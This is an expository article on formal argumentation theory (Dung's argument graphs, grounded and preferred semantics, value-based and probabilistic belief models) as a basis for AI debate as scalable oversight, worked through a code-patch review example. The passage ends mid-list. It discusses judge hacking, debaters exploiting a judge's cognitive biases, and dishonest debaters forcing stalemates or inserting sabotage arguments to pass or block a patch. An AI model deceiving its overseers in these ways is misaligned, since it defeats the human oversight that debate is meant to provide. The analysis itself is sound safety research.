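# Formal argumentation as a model of debate and persuasion, and whether it can support AI debate as oversight

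## Background: argument graphs, audiences and AI debate

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, records which arguments count against which others, and works out which ones a reasonable person could accept. It took its present shape in the 1990s as a theory of how people reason with incomplete and conflicting information. AI debate, proposed in 2018, is a way to supervise AI systems in which two systems argue over a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. It is meant for training systems whose work their trainers cannot check unaided. Both rest on the idea that a claim can earn trust by withstanding objections. If that idea is sound, a theory of which arguments withstand objections should help determine when to trust a debate's verdict.

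### Argument graphs and their audiences

The standard model comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), who wanted a precise version of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The paper opens with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that talks are impossible because the other's government refuses to recognise theirs. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the other's government terrorist, which, if true, would excuse the refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has had the last word.

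Dung turns this into three arguments and three attacks. The opening argument and the reply attack each other, and the charge of terrorism attacks the reply. An argument graph, also called an abstract argumentation framework, consists of a set of arguments and a relation on that set that specifies which arguments attack which. Attacks have a direction, so one argument can attack another without being attacked back. An attack in the graph doesn't necessarily succeed. Whether it does depends on the semantics, a rule that takes only the graph as input and returns the acceptable arguments.

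Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments, and ignores its internal structure. The graph shows only which arguments attack which, not their wording, evidence, speaker or plausibility. In the example, it would look the same whether the charge of terrorism was well documented or pure slander.

Dung's theory ignores the content of arguments, so the same rule applies to a lawsuit, a diagnosis or a quarrel between governments. This generality also let Dung show that several existing systems for reasoning with incomplete information were special cases of the theory. But the discarded content is often what a listener would want to check, and someone has to read the debate and decide which arguments attack which before the theory can be applied.

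The argument graph also leaves out the audience. Hunter and Thimm (2018), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, add it by giving each argument a probability that represents how far a listener believes it. Their example is a viewer watching a televised debate at home. She can draw up the argument graph from what the speakers say, but she cannot contribute counterarguments of her own. She also has prior knowledge of the topic, so she may disbelieve some or even all of the arguments, including ones that nobody on the programme attacked.

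An audience here means the people or models who hear a debate and form beliefs about its arguments. The judge is the member of the audience whose verdict decides the debate. AI debate depends on this verdict, though much everyday persuasion has an audience and no judge.

### The AI debate proposal

AI debate is meant to solve the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise an AI system reliably when it is more capable than its supervisor. Developers commonly train AI systems by rewarding the outputs that people rate highly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that once a system exceeds human ability, people may be unable to tell efficiently whether its behaviour is desirable or whether its justification for that behaviour is good. If so, the reward no longer reliably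 indicates which behaviour is desirable.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to help people judge tasks of rising difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks, the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a person to find. A second system could point it out, but the person may be no better at judging that criticism. The criticism may then need its own critic, and continuing this exchange leads to a debate.

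The board game Go gives a reason to think the regress might end at a point people can judge. A novice who cannot judge a champion program's move can watch another copy of the program reply, follow the replies to the end of the game and count the score.

In its simplest version the debate game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
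3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is needed only during training; once the systems have learned to play, a user can take the answer from step 2.

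"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate stopped there. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and one debate follows a single path through it. The hope is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree.

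All of this depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater trained to win would learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

In the proposal, nobody assigns the debaters a side, although the word "debate" suggests otherwise. Both may defend the same answer, and neither has to lie. Experimenters usually do assign sides, with one debater defending the truth and the other a falsehood, since this shows directly whether honesty wins.

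Researchers have since gone from proposing debate to training models with it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, a second criticises it, and the first rebuts the criticism. An AI judge, instead of a person, then gives a verdict and provides the reward.

### A running example: the code patch

A small software example connects the two lines of work. An AI system has written a patch (a change to an existing program), and a human reviewer has to decide whether to deploy it. The reviewer has not read the rest of the program and does not have time to. Five arguments come up.

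| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | "This code patch is safe to deploy" | nothing |
| B | "It removes an input check" | A |
| C | "The check is repeated upstream" | B |
| D | "The tests were never run" | A |
| E | "The log shows that they ran" | D |

An input check is code that rejects malformed or malicious data before the program acts on it. "Upstream" means in code that handles the same data earlier. The argument graph for this case consists of the set of arguments {A, B, C, D, E} and four attacks: B on A, C on B, D on A, and E on D.

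The graph contains two separate lines of objection to A, whereas good play under the debate rules of Irving and colleagues follows only one. A debater who switches lines concedes, so a critic who opens with B, hears C and turns to D has lost. The critic therefore chooses whether the judge sees A, B, C or A, D, E. Each sequence consists of a solution, a critique and a rebuttal.

### Surviving attack, being believed, being true

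Argument C may have three different properties: it may survive the other side's attacks, the reviewer may believe it, and it may be true. In the graph above, it survives trivially because nobody attacks it. Its truth depends on the program, not on what anyone in the debate says or thinks.

An argument can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the log that E relies on comes from an earlier version of the patch, and neither debater notices. Then E goes unattacked and the reviewer has good reason to believe it, but it gives no support to the patch under review. If E is the claim that the tests ran on this version, it may be false. Or suppose the upstream check exists and works, but the reviewer was once misled by a similar assurance. The reviewer then disbelieves C, even though it is true and unattacked.

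In Dung's account, a rational agent believes a statement if the argument for it survives the counterarguments. This describes an ideal reasoner, and Hunter and Thimm loosen the link between survival and belief because real audiences often reason differently. Not every departure from the ideal is an error, though. A reviewer who knows that the log is out of date is right to disbelieve E, whatever its status in the graph, because the graph contains only the arguments that somebody put into it.

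For debate to work as oversight, the judge's beliefs must track the truth. Debaters are rewarded according to the judge's verdict, which depends on what the judge believes, so truth affects the reward only through the judge. Training pushes debaters towards honesty if the judge tends to believe true arguments and reject false ones, but towards sounding expert if the judge tends to believe whatever sounds expert. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic tension in debate, since models have an incentive to persuade the judge and persuasion need not coincide with honesty. When a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, researchers call this judge hacking.

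For some questions, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the example of solving a system of algebraic equations, where anyone can substitute the proposed solution and see whether it works. Answers to safety questions about code can seldom be checked so easily, and the same is true of another of the paper's examples, which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial.

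In debate, the reward depends on what the judge believes but the goal is truth, and an argument's survival under attack is the proposed way to connect them. This requires two links. First, false arguments should fall to attack more often than true ones, because a capable opponent is looking for the flaw. Second, the judge should believe the arguments that survive and give up those that do not. The central claim of Irving and colleagues combines the two links, since refuting a lie takes both an opponent who can find the refutation and a judge who can recognise it. The first link fails in the case of the stale log, and the second in the case of the distrustful reviewer. Irving and colleagues also worry about the second link. They ask what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and they cite belief bias, the human tendency to rate arguments by whether the conclusion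 seems right instead of whether the logic holds.

Recent experiments suggest that what people believe after a debate depends only partly on what is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so more than four in ten still chose the false statement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates over who committed the crime in a detective story. Devices such as needless jargon and extra length moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers gave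 these devices to the side accusing an innocent suspect as often as to the side accusing the culprit.

### Why proofs come before experiments

Research on argument graphs and on AI debate has produced theorems, but both also depend on evidence that theorems can't supply. Dung concedes that nobody can formally prove the theory of argument graphs "correct" as an account of human argument, and that convincing examples have to support it instead. Irving and colleagues proved a result about how hard a question AI debate can settle, but the judge in their proof is an algorithm. They write that whether people judge well enough is an empirical question. Theorists are still improving the debate protocols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, presents one with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems.

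A proof of this kind shows what follows if the debaters and the judge behave in a stated way. Buhl and colleagues make this dependence unusually explicit in their sketch of a safety case built around debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. One of their assumptions is "good human input", which requires human judges to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. If the judges don't, the safety case fails even though the mathematics is still valid. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

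The theory has to come first because "Does debate work?" is too vague to test, and experimenters need the theory to decide what to measure. They can then test whether listeners lower their belief in an argument when they come to believe another that attacks it, and whether they restore that belief once a third argument defeats the attacker.

Experiments are also limited because researchers can only check whether belief tracks truth when they know the truth, while oversight matters most on questions where nobody does. Irving and colleagues suggested letting the debaters see information hidden from the judge, so that a debater's extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. Many later experiments use this design. But a judge who lacks a document is in a different position from one who could not follow the reasoning even with the document, so applying results from the first case to the second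 requires an argument as well as data.

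## Theory: which arguments in a debate stand

An argument graph shows which arguments attack which, but not which ones to accept. For the code patch, most readers could work this out by starting at the end. Nobody has answered C or E, so both stand. They defeat B and D, which are A's only attackers, so A stands too. Dung's definitions turn this reasoning into a method that works on graphs of any size, including those where arguments attack each other in a circle and there is no end to start from.

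### Conflict, defence and labels

Dung builds the theory on two properties of a set S of arguments.

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker.

A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the patch graph, {A, C} is conflict-free but not admissible, because neither member attacks D. The set {A, C, E} is admissible. The empty set is also admissible, because it has no members to defend.

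*An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) shows by example why conflict-freeness alone is too weak. John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a two-seat tandem. Each person's wish is a reason to expect that person to ride. These three arguments do not attack one another, so the set is conflict-free, yet their conclusions cannot all be true. Further arguments, such as "Mary and Suzy will ride, so John will not", attack them. The original three do not attack these arguments in return, so the set is not admissible.

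Labels are often easier to work with than sets. Each argument is labelled in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. A labelling is complete if it meets two conditions.

1. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out.
2. An argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in.

Every other argument is undecided. Complete semantics, which returns all complete labellings of a graph, therefore allows a person to abstain on an argument only when there are not sufficient grounds to accept or reject it. An argument without attackers trivially meets the first condition, so it is always in.

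### The grounded procedure

A graph may have several complete labellings. Grounded semantics picks the one with the fewest arguments labelled "in", and there is always exactly one such labelling. For a finite graph, the following procedure finds it.

1. Label in every argument that has no attackers.
2. Label out every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Label in every remaining argument whose attackers are all out.
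4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no new labels.
5. Label whatever is left undecided.

On the patch graph, C and E are in at step 1. They attack B and D, which are therefore out. Both attackers of A are now out, so A is in, and the procedure ends with nothing undecided.

Dung expresses the same procedure as a function F that takes a set of arguments and returns every argument the set defends. F(∅) = {C, E}, because only unattacked arguments need no defenders, and F({C, E}) = {A, C, E}. Applying F again returns the same set, so {A, C, E} is the least fixed point of F, which is the set that grounded semantics accepts.

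Without E, the argument that the log shows the tests ran, D has no attacker left, so D is in. A is then out, even though C still defeats B, because a single undefeated objection is enough to reject an argument.

### Circles of attack

Two other rules can leave fewer arguments undecided. Preferred semantics returns the complete labellings whose set of accepted arguments cannot be enlarged. Stable semantics returns the complete labellings that leave no argument undecided.

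Preferred and stable semantics differ from grounded semantics even when the only arguments are two that attack each other. Dung's example is a pair of arguments about Richard Nixon: he was a Quaker, so he was a pacifist, and he was a Republican, so he was not. Grounded semantics leaves both arguments undecided. The other two each return two labellings, one for each way of settling the conflict.

The patch graph gains such a pair if a critic insists that the log must be wrong because the tests never ran, which adds an attack from D on E. Grounded semantics still accepts C and rejects B, but D, E and A become undecided. Preferred semantics gives one labelling in which E and A are in, and another in which D is in and A is out.

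Three arguments that attack each other in a circle behave differently again. Dung gives an example from a version of the stable marriage problem in which anyone may marry anyone. Three people in a circle each love the next. X is the marriage of the first and second, Y that of the second and third, and Z that of the third and first. Y attacks X because the second person would leave the first for the third. Z attacks Y and X attacks Z for the same reason.

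If X is in, its attacker Y must be out, so Y's attacker Z must be in. But X attacks Z, so Z must be out, which is a contradiction. Assuming X is out leads to a contradiction in the same way. The only complete labelling therefore leaves all three undecided. Grounded and preferred semantics both return this labelling, while stable semantics returns none.

| Semantics | Patch graph | Two arguments attacking each other | Circle of three |
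|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | A, C and E in | three labellings: neither in, the first in, the second in | all undecided |
| Grounded | A, C and E in | both undecided | all undecided |
| Preferred | A, C and E in | two labellings, with one argument in each | all undecided |
| Stable | A, C and E in | two labellings, with one argument in each | no labelling |

The four rules agree on the patch graph because it contains no infinite chain of attacks. Dung proved that any graph without such a chain has exactly one complete labelling, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite graph, only a circle of attacks can produce an infinite chain. If every statement in a debate after the first attacks only one statement, and always an earlier one, the graph is a tree and all four rules give the same result. The choice of rule matters once debaters can use an earlier argument to attack a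 later one, as the critic did with D and E.

### Debate as a game

Two players can argue over a single argument instead of labelling the whole graph. The proponent puts forward A. The opponent attacks it with another argument, the proponent attacks that argument, and they continue until one of them has no reply and loses. In the patch graph, the opponent can open with B or D, and the proponent has an answer to each.

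The proponent has a heavier burden of proof than the opponent. In the game described in *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (2014), the proponent has to win every branch, while the opponent needs to win only one. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski show that grounded semantics accepts an argument exactly when its proponent can persuade an opponent who is as sceptical as possible. The tool described in *ABDA-NL* (2026) lets a user play a related game against a computer, in which the proponent must maintain that an argument "has to be the case", while the opponent need only maintain that a counterargument "can be the case".

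Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, trace the connection to a pair of rules that two research communities had studied separately.

- An argument is defeated if some argument that is not defeated attacks it.
- A position in a game is won if some move leads to a position that is not won.

These are the same rule with the arrows reversed, so an attack by B on A becomes a move from A to B. A position is won or lost for the player whose turn it is, and that player must attack the current argument. An argument that is in therefore corresponds to a lost position, because every available attack fails, and an argument that is out corresponds to a won position. Undecided arguments correspond to draws, in which the players can repeat the same cycle of moves forever.

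On a finite tree, draws are impossible. Arguments at the tips have no attackers, so they are in. Once all of an argument's attackers are labelled, it is in if they are all out, and otherwise it is out. Repeating this level by level labels the opening claim. Game theorists solve win-lose games in the same way, working back from the final positions.

The correspondence also covers how long the game lasts. Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher, in *Winning by Numbers*, use a numbering of accepted and rejected arguments. An accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has none. A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers. In the patch graph, C and E get 1, B and D get 2, and A gets 3. When the winner hurries and the loser delays, the number of moves left after an argument is played is one less than the argument's number.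 For A, the two moves left are an objection and a reply.

This equivalence makes AI debate appealing in theory, and it underlies Irving and colleagues' result that debate can in principle settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. If both sides play perfectly, a single line of argument ends in the proponent's favour exactly when the opening claim is labelled "in", so the judge can learn the claim's label from that line without seeing the rest of the tree.

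A debate shows the judge far less than a full proof would, but it relies heavily on the debaters playing well. Suppose every argument has ten possible replies and the exchange runs for six levels. There are then 10⁶, or a million, final replies, while one debate shows the judge a single line of six. If the judge could tell whether each final reply holds, a full proof that the opening claim stands would need one good answer to each of the ten objections at the first, third and fifth levels, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 lines.

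In the patch graph without E, A is out because nobody can answer D. But if the critic opens with B, the proponent replies with C and wins, and the judge has seen every objection to A answered even though A is out. The result matches the label only if the critic finds the right objection, which here is D.

### The cost of computing a verdict

When a semantics returns several labellings, we can ask whether an argument is credulously accepted, meaning that at least one labelling labels it "in", or sceptically accepted, meaning that all of them do. Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues (2019) list the difficulty of each problem in *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models*, a report on a contest between programs that compute these semantics.

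| Semantics | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

P-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here a labelling that accepts the argument, but known methods for finding one can take exponential time. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder still, because a counterexample would be a preferred labelling that does not accept the argument, and checking that a labelling is preferred is already coNP-complete.

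Grounded semantics takes little computation by comparison. Bowers and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. A computer could label the million-reply tree in moments, so the obstacle for oversight is getting the tree.

### Strength by degrees

Labels treat a barely answered objection like a demolished one. A gradual semantics gives each argument a number between 0 and 1 instead. One of the simplest is the h-categorizer:

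strength(a) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of a's attackers)

C and E have no attackers, so each has strength 1. B and D each have one attacker of strength 1, so each has strength 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A has two attackers of strength 0.5, so its strength is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Removing E raises D's strength to 1 and lowers A's from 0.5 to 0.4 under the h-categorizer, whereas under grounded semantics it reverses the verdict on A.

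The number is not a finer measure of acceptance. Two arguments that only attack each other each get about 0.62, the solution of x = 1 / (1 + x). That is higher than A's score, even though their conflict is unresolved and all of A's attackers have been refuted. Refuted objections still lower an argument's strength, and their effects add up. If a critic raises ten objections to A and the proponent refutes each with an unattacked reply, A's strength is 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 0.17. A critic rewarded for lowering this number would benefit from raising as many bad objections as possible.

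QuAD, short for quantitative argumentation debate, starts from a weight for each argument that reflects its plausibility before anyone replies. If an argument has attackers and no supporters, its strength is

strength(a) = w(a) × the product of (1 − strength(b)) over all attackers b

where w(a) is the starting weight. With every weight at 0.5, C and E keep 0.5. B and D drop to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and A drops to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.28. So A ends below its starting weight although grounded semantics accepts it.

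This result is defensible. With a weight of 0.5, C and E are no better than even bets, so B and D should keep some of their strength. If C and E start at 1, the strengths of B and D fall to 0 and A keeps its full 0.5. In QuAD, the damage from an answered objection therefore reflects doubt about the answer, whereas under the h-categorizer even a perfect answer leaves the objection with half its strength. But the QuAD result is only as good as the starting weights, which the graph does not supply.

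QuAD also allows arguments to support one another. Dung's graphs have no such relation: E helps A only by attacking D, and a positive reason to trust the patch has nowhere to go. If an argument has supporters and no attackers, QuAD uses

strength(a) = 1 − (1 − w(a)) × the product of (1 − strength(s)) over all supporters s

If an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages the results of the attack and support formulas. Suppose someone adds "A second engineer approved the patch", with weight 0.5, as a supporter of A. The support formula gives 0.75, the attack formula still gives 0.28, and A ends at about 0.52.

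Averaging has the odd effect that a nearly worthless reason raises A's strength nearly half as much as a respectable one. When a supporter's own strength is barely above zero, the support formula still gives about 0.5, and the average lifts A from 0.28 to 0.39. How best to combine support with attack remains unsettled. One of the challenges in Yu, van der Torre and Markovich's *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation* is to extend Dung's approach to balancing, the weighing of reasons for and against, which depends on support.

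### What could justify one rule over another

Dung defends the theory partly by showing that it reproduces solutions people had reached by other methods. For instance, the solutions that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined for cooperative games are exactly the sets that stable semantics accepts. This match supports the general approach but doesn't single out one semantics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every such game had a solution, but a ten-person game was later shown to have none. Dung concludes that a graph without a stable labelling need not contain a mistake. The love triangle, for example, is a real predicament, and it is useful to know that no arrangement would last.

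Baroni and colleagues reported no consensus on which semantics is best, and suggested that the choice depends on the use. Stable semantics suits puzzles such as sudoku, where "no solution" is a useful answer. It is poorly suited to reasoning from imperfect rules of thumb, because a problem in one part of the graph can affect the rest. A debater could sabotage a debate by adding one self-attacking argument on an unrelated subject. If nobody refutes it, the whole graph has no stable labelling. Every argument, including both A and its attackers, then counts as sceptically accepted under the convention that Gaggl and colleagues follow.

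For oversight, the choice between grounded and preferred semantics largely determines who bears the burden of proof. In the version of the patch graph where D and E attack each other, grounded semantics leaves A undecided, and a cautious reviewer does not deploy. A dishonest critic can therefore block a good patch by forcing a stalemate. Under preferred semantics with credulous acceptance, A is accepted, so a dishonest proponent can get a bad patch through with only a stalemate. When a bad deployment does far more harm than a delay, the grounded rule is the better choice.

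But that caution can be excessive. Suppose two engineers agree that some later code repeats the input check, but one says only the parser does and the other says only the database layer does. Their arguments attack each other, and both attack B. Preferred semantics accepts A under either account, as long as E still defeats D. Grounded semantics leaves A undecided, because it leaves both engineers' arguments undecided and so doesn't count B as defeated. Most reviewers would probably accept A, as preferred semantics does, though how people actually judge such graphs has to be tested by experiment.

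### Verdicts on what nobody has said

Under any of these rules, an argument's status depends only on the arguments that somebody put forward. If a debater notices that the log is stale and adds this as F, an attack on E, then F is in, E is out, D is in and A is out, although the program has not changed. A critic of formal argumentation can fairly object that "in" means only "nobody has answered this yet".

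A property that Baroni and colleagues call directionality limits the damage. Under complete, grounded and preferred semantics, an argument's label depends only on its attackers, their attackers and so on, so an unspoken argument elsewhere in the graph makes no difference. In the patch example, a new argument can overturn the verdict only through an attack on A, C or E, since further attacks on B or D would do A no harm. A reviewer testing the verdict can therefore concentrate on finding attacks on those three arguments.

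In an open-ended dispute there may always be another reply. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) covers graphs with infinitely many arguments, each with a finite number of attackers that a program can list. If an argument is accepted under grounded semantics, a program can confirm this in finitely many steps. If it is not accepted, the program may run forever, and no program can avoid this in every case. For credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, a program can always confirm rejection but not always acceptance. Both guarantees assume a full list of attackers for every argument, which no actual debate provides.

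Dung compares default reasoning to arguing with Nature, where a conclusion holds as long as no counterargument turns up. AI debate replaces Nature, which does not search for counterarguments, with an opponent who gains by finding them. How much an unanswered argument can be trusted then depends on how well that opponent could search. The graph does not record the search. It contains the same five arguments whether a critic checked the log and found it current or never opened it.

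## Theory: which arguments an audience believes

Two people can hear the same debate, agree about which arguments attack which, and still disagree about who won. Dung's theory can't easily explain this disagreement, because it computes the accepted arguments from the graph of attacks alone. In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who studies legal reasoning, addressed this with value-based argumentation frameworks, in which an attack can succeed for one audience and fail for another.

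### Audiences that rank values differently

Bench-Capon labels each argument with the value it promotes, such as safety or liberty, and represents an audience as a ranking of these values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Deleting the failed attacks leaves an ordinary argument graph, and applying preferred semantics to it determines which arguments the audience accepts.

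Suppose a team is arguing about when to release a patch. One argument, "Release it today, because customers are waiting", promotes speed. Another, "Wait, because new code may have security holes", promotes security. The two attack each other. An audience that puts speed first accepts releasing today, and one that puts security first accepts waiting. Then somebody adds, "The version in use has a worse hole", which also promotes security and attacks the argument for waiting. The security-first audience now rejects waiting, because both arguments promote the same value, and accepts releasing today, as the speed-first audience still does.

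Bench-Capon calls an argument subjectively acceptable if some audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. The argument for releasing today was at first only subjectively acceptable, but the remark about the existing hole made it objectively acceptable. A persuader who doesn't know how the audience ranks its values should look for remarks that make an argument objectively acceptable.

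A ranking also breaks many stalemates, because when two arguments attack each other and promote different values, only the attack from the argument with the higher-ranked value succeeds. Bench-Capon showed that an audience has exactly one preferred labelling if every circle of attacks includes arguments with at least two different values.

The model works less well for disputes about facts, because how an audience ranks values has no bearing on whether the tests ran. Bench-Capon gives factual arguments a value of their own, truth, which every reasonable audience ranks first. If we treat all five arguments in the patch graph as factual, every attack succeeds and every audience accepts A, C and E, so representing a reviewer who doubts the log requires a different model.

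### Belief as a probability

In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2012), Thimm proposed giving arguments degrees of belief instead of labels, and Hunter and Thimm developed this into the epistemic approach. It assigns each set of arguments S a probability P(S) that the arguments in S are sound and all the others are not. These probabilities sum to 1. The belief in a single argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it.

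Take two arguments, X and Y, with no attacks between them. A listener gives probability 0.1 to neither being sound, 0.2 to X alone, 0.3 to Y alone and 0.4 to both. The listener's belief in X is then 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the belief in Y is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

A threshold converts beliefs back into labels. An argument is in if belief in it is above 0.5, out if it is below 0.5, and undecided if it is exactly 0.5. This conversion loses information, since beliefs of 0.51 and 1 both count as in.

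Probability has another use in this literature that is easy to confuse with belief. In the constellations approach, the probability of an argument is the chance that it belongs in the graph. Polberg, Hunter and Thimm (2017) explain in *Belief in Attacks in Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* that this suits a persuader who is unsure which arguments the listener knows about. In the epistemic approach, the listener has heard everything in the graph, and the only uncertainty is how much of it they believe.

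Hunter and Thimm connect a listener's beliefs to the attacks between arguments through a set of conditions, which those beliefs may or may not satisfy.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rational | if a attacks b and the belief in a is above 0.5, the belief in b is at most 0.5 |
| Coherent | if a attacks b, the beliefs in a and b sum to at most 1 |
| Founded | the belief in every unattacked argument is 1 |
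| Semi-optimistic | the belief in an attacked argument is at least 1 minus the sum of the beliefs in its attackers |
| Justifiable | coherent, founded and semi-optimistic together |
| Ternary | every belief is 0, 0.5 or 1 |

Coherence sets an upper limit on belief in an argument, and semi-optimism sets a lower limit. Rationality is a weaker form of coherence. Someone who believes D to degree 0.9 and A to degree 0.5 is rational in this sense but not coherent, because the two beliefs sum to 1.4, which is more than 1.

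### The reviewer's beliefs about the patch

Suppose the reviewer in the running example trusts the engineers' account of the upstream check but not the test log, and gives C a belief of 0.9 and E 0.4. Coherence and semi-optimism then determine most of the reviewer's beliefs in the other arguments.

| Argument | Belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C, "The check is repeated upstream" | 0.9 | the reviewer's own estimate |
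| E, "The log shows that they ran" | 0.4 | the reviewer's own estimate |
| B, "It removes an input check" | 0.1 | ceiling and floor are both 1 − 0.9 |
| D, "The tests were never run" | 0.6 | ceiling and floor are both 1 − 0.4 |
| A, "This code patch is safe to deploy" | 0.3 to 0.4 | ceiling 1 − 0.6, floor 1 − (0.1 + 0.6) |

The reviewer therefore rejects A, which grounded semantics accepts. The disagreement comes entirely from E. If the beliefs in C and E were both 1, B and D would fall to 0 and A would rise to 1.

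A has a range of possible values because the reviewer's separate beliefs in the objections B and D don't determine how likely both are to be sound. Suppose A is sound exactly when neither B nor D is. If B and D are never sound together, A gets 1 − (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.3. If B is sound only when D is, A gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If they are independent, A gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

Nobody attacked E, but the reviewer, like the television viewer described earlier, can disbelieve an argument without voicing an objection. The reviewer's belief of 0.4 in E is exactly what coherence and semi-optimism would give if the reviewer had privately thought of an objection to E and believed it to 0.6. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2019) gives the example of Rachel, whom a program is trying to persuade to stop smoking. The program suggests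 yoga classes, and nothing in its graph attacks the suggestion. But Rachel uses a wheelchair, which the program has no record of, and the classes would not suit her. She strongly disagrees and ends the conversation.

A private objection is a good reason for disbelief, but prejudice against whoever wrote the log could produce the same 0.4. The model includes the number but not the reason for it, which anyone deciding whether to trust the reviewer's verdict would want to know.

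Belief in argument B is hard to measure because B leaves its conclusion unstated. The reviewer can see in the code that the patch removes a check, so as a statement of fact B deserves a belief near 1. Together with the belief of 0.9 in C, that would break coherence. The conflict disappears if B is read as an argument with the unstated conclusion "so the patch is unsafe", which the reviewer doubts after hearing C. Logicians call an argument with unstated parts an enthymeme, and most arguments in real debates are enthymemes. An experimenter who asks "Do you believe that the patch removes an input check?" will measure belief in the stated fact alone and wrongly record the reviewer as incoherent.

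### Dung's semantics as special cases

Assigning a belief of 1 to accepted arguments, 0 to rejected ones and 0.5 to undecided ones recovers Dung's semantics. Each complete labelling, including the grounded, preferred and stable ones, then corresponds to one assignment of beliefs.

If a finite graph has no cycles of attack, a justifiable listener's beliefs must match the grounded labels. So the reviewer who rejects A must have broken one of the three conditions. That condition is foundedness, which fails at both C and E.

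When arguments attack each other in a circle, more than one set of beliefs can be justifiable. For Dung's two arguments about Nixon, any two beliefs that sum to 1 are justifiable. Thimm showed how to find the standard labellings among these possibilities using entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a probability function. The justifiable function with the highest entropy always matches the grounded labelling, and for Nixon it gives both arguments 0.5. The justifiable functions with the lowest entropy match the stable labellings, where these exist. In the Nixon example, they give one argument 1 and the other 0.

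Hunter and Thimm also state, incorrectly, that beliefs correspond to a complete labelling exactly when they are coherent, founded and ternary. A counterexample is a chain in which C attacks B and B attacks A, with belief 1 in C and 0 in both B and A. These beliefs are coherent because no argument and its attacker have beliefs that sum to more than 1, founded because the unattacked argument C has belief 1, and ternary because every belief is 0 or 1. But A's only attacker is out, so a complete labelling must have A in. The conditions set upper limits on belief and require full belief in unattacked arguments, but none requires a listener to accept an argument whose attackers are all out.

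Adding semi-optimism repairs the chain but not every graph. An argument with two attackers at 0.5 has a floor of 0, so a listener may reject it outright although neither attacker is in. Polberg and colleagues use conditions that avoid both problems. Their paper also covers doubts about attacks, but if the listener believes every attack in the graph, a complete assignment has to be coherent, ternary and

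- trusting: the listener believes an argument if they disbelieve all its attackers;
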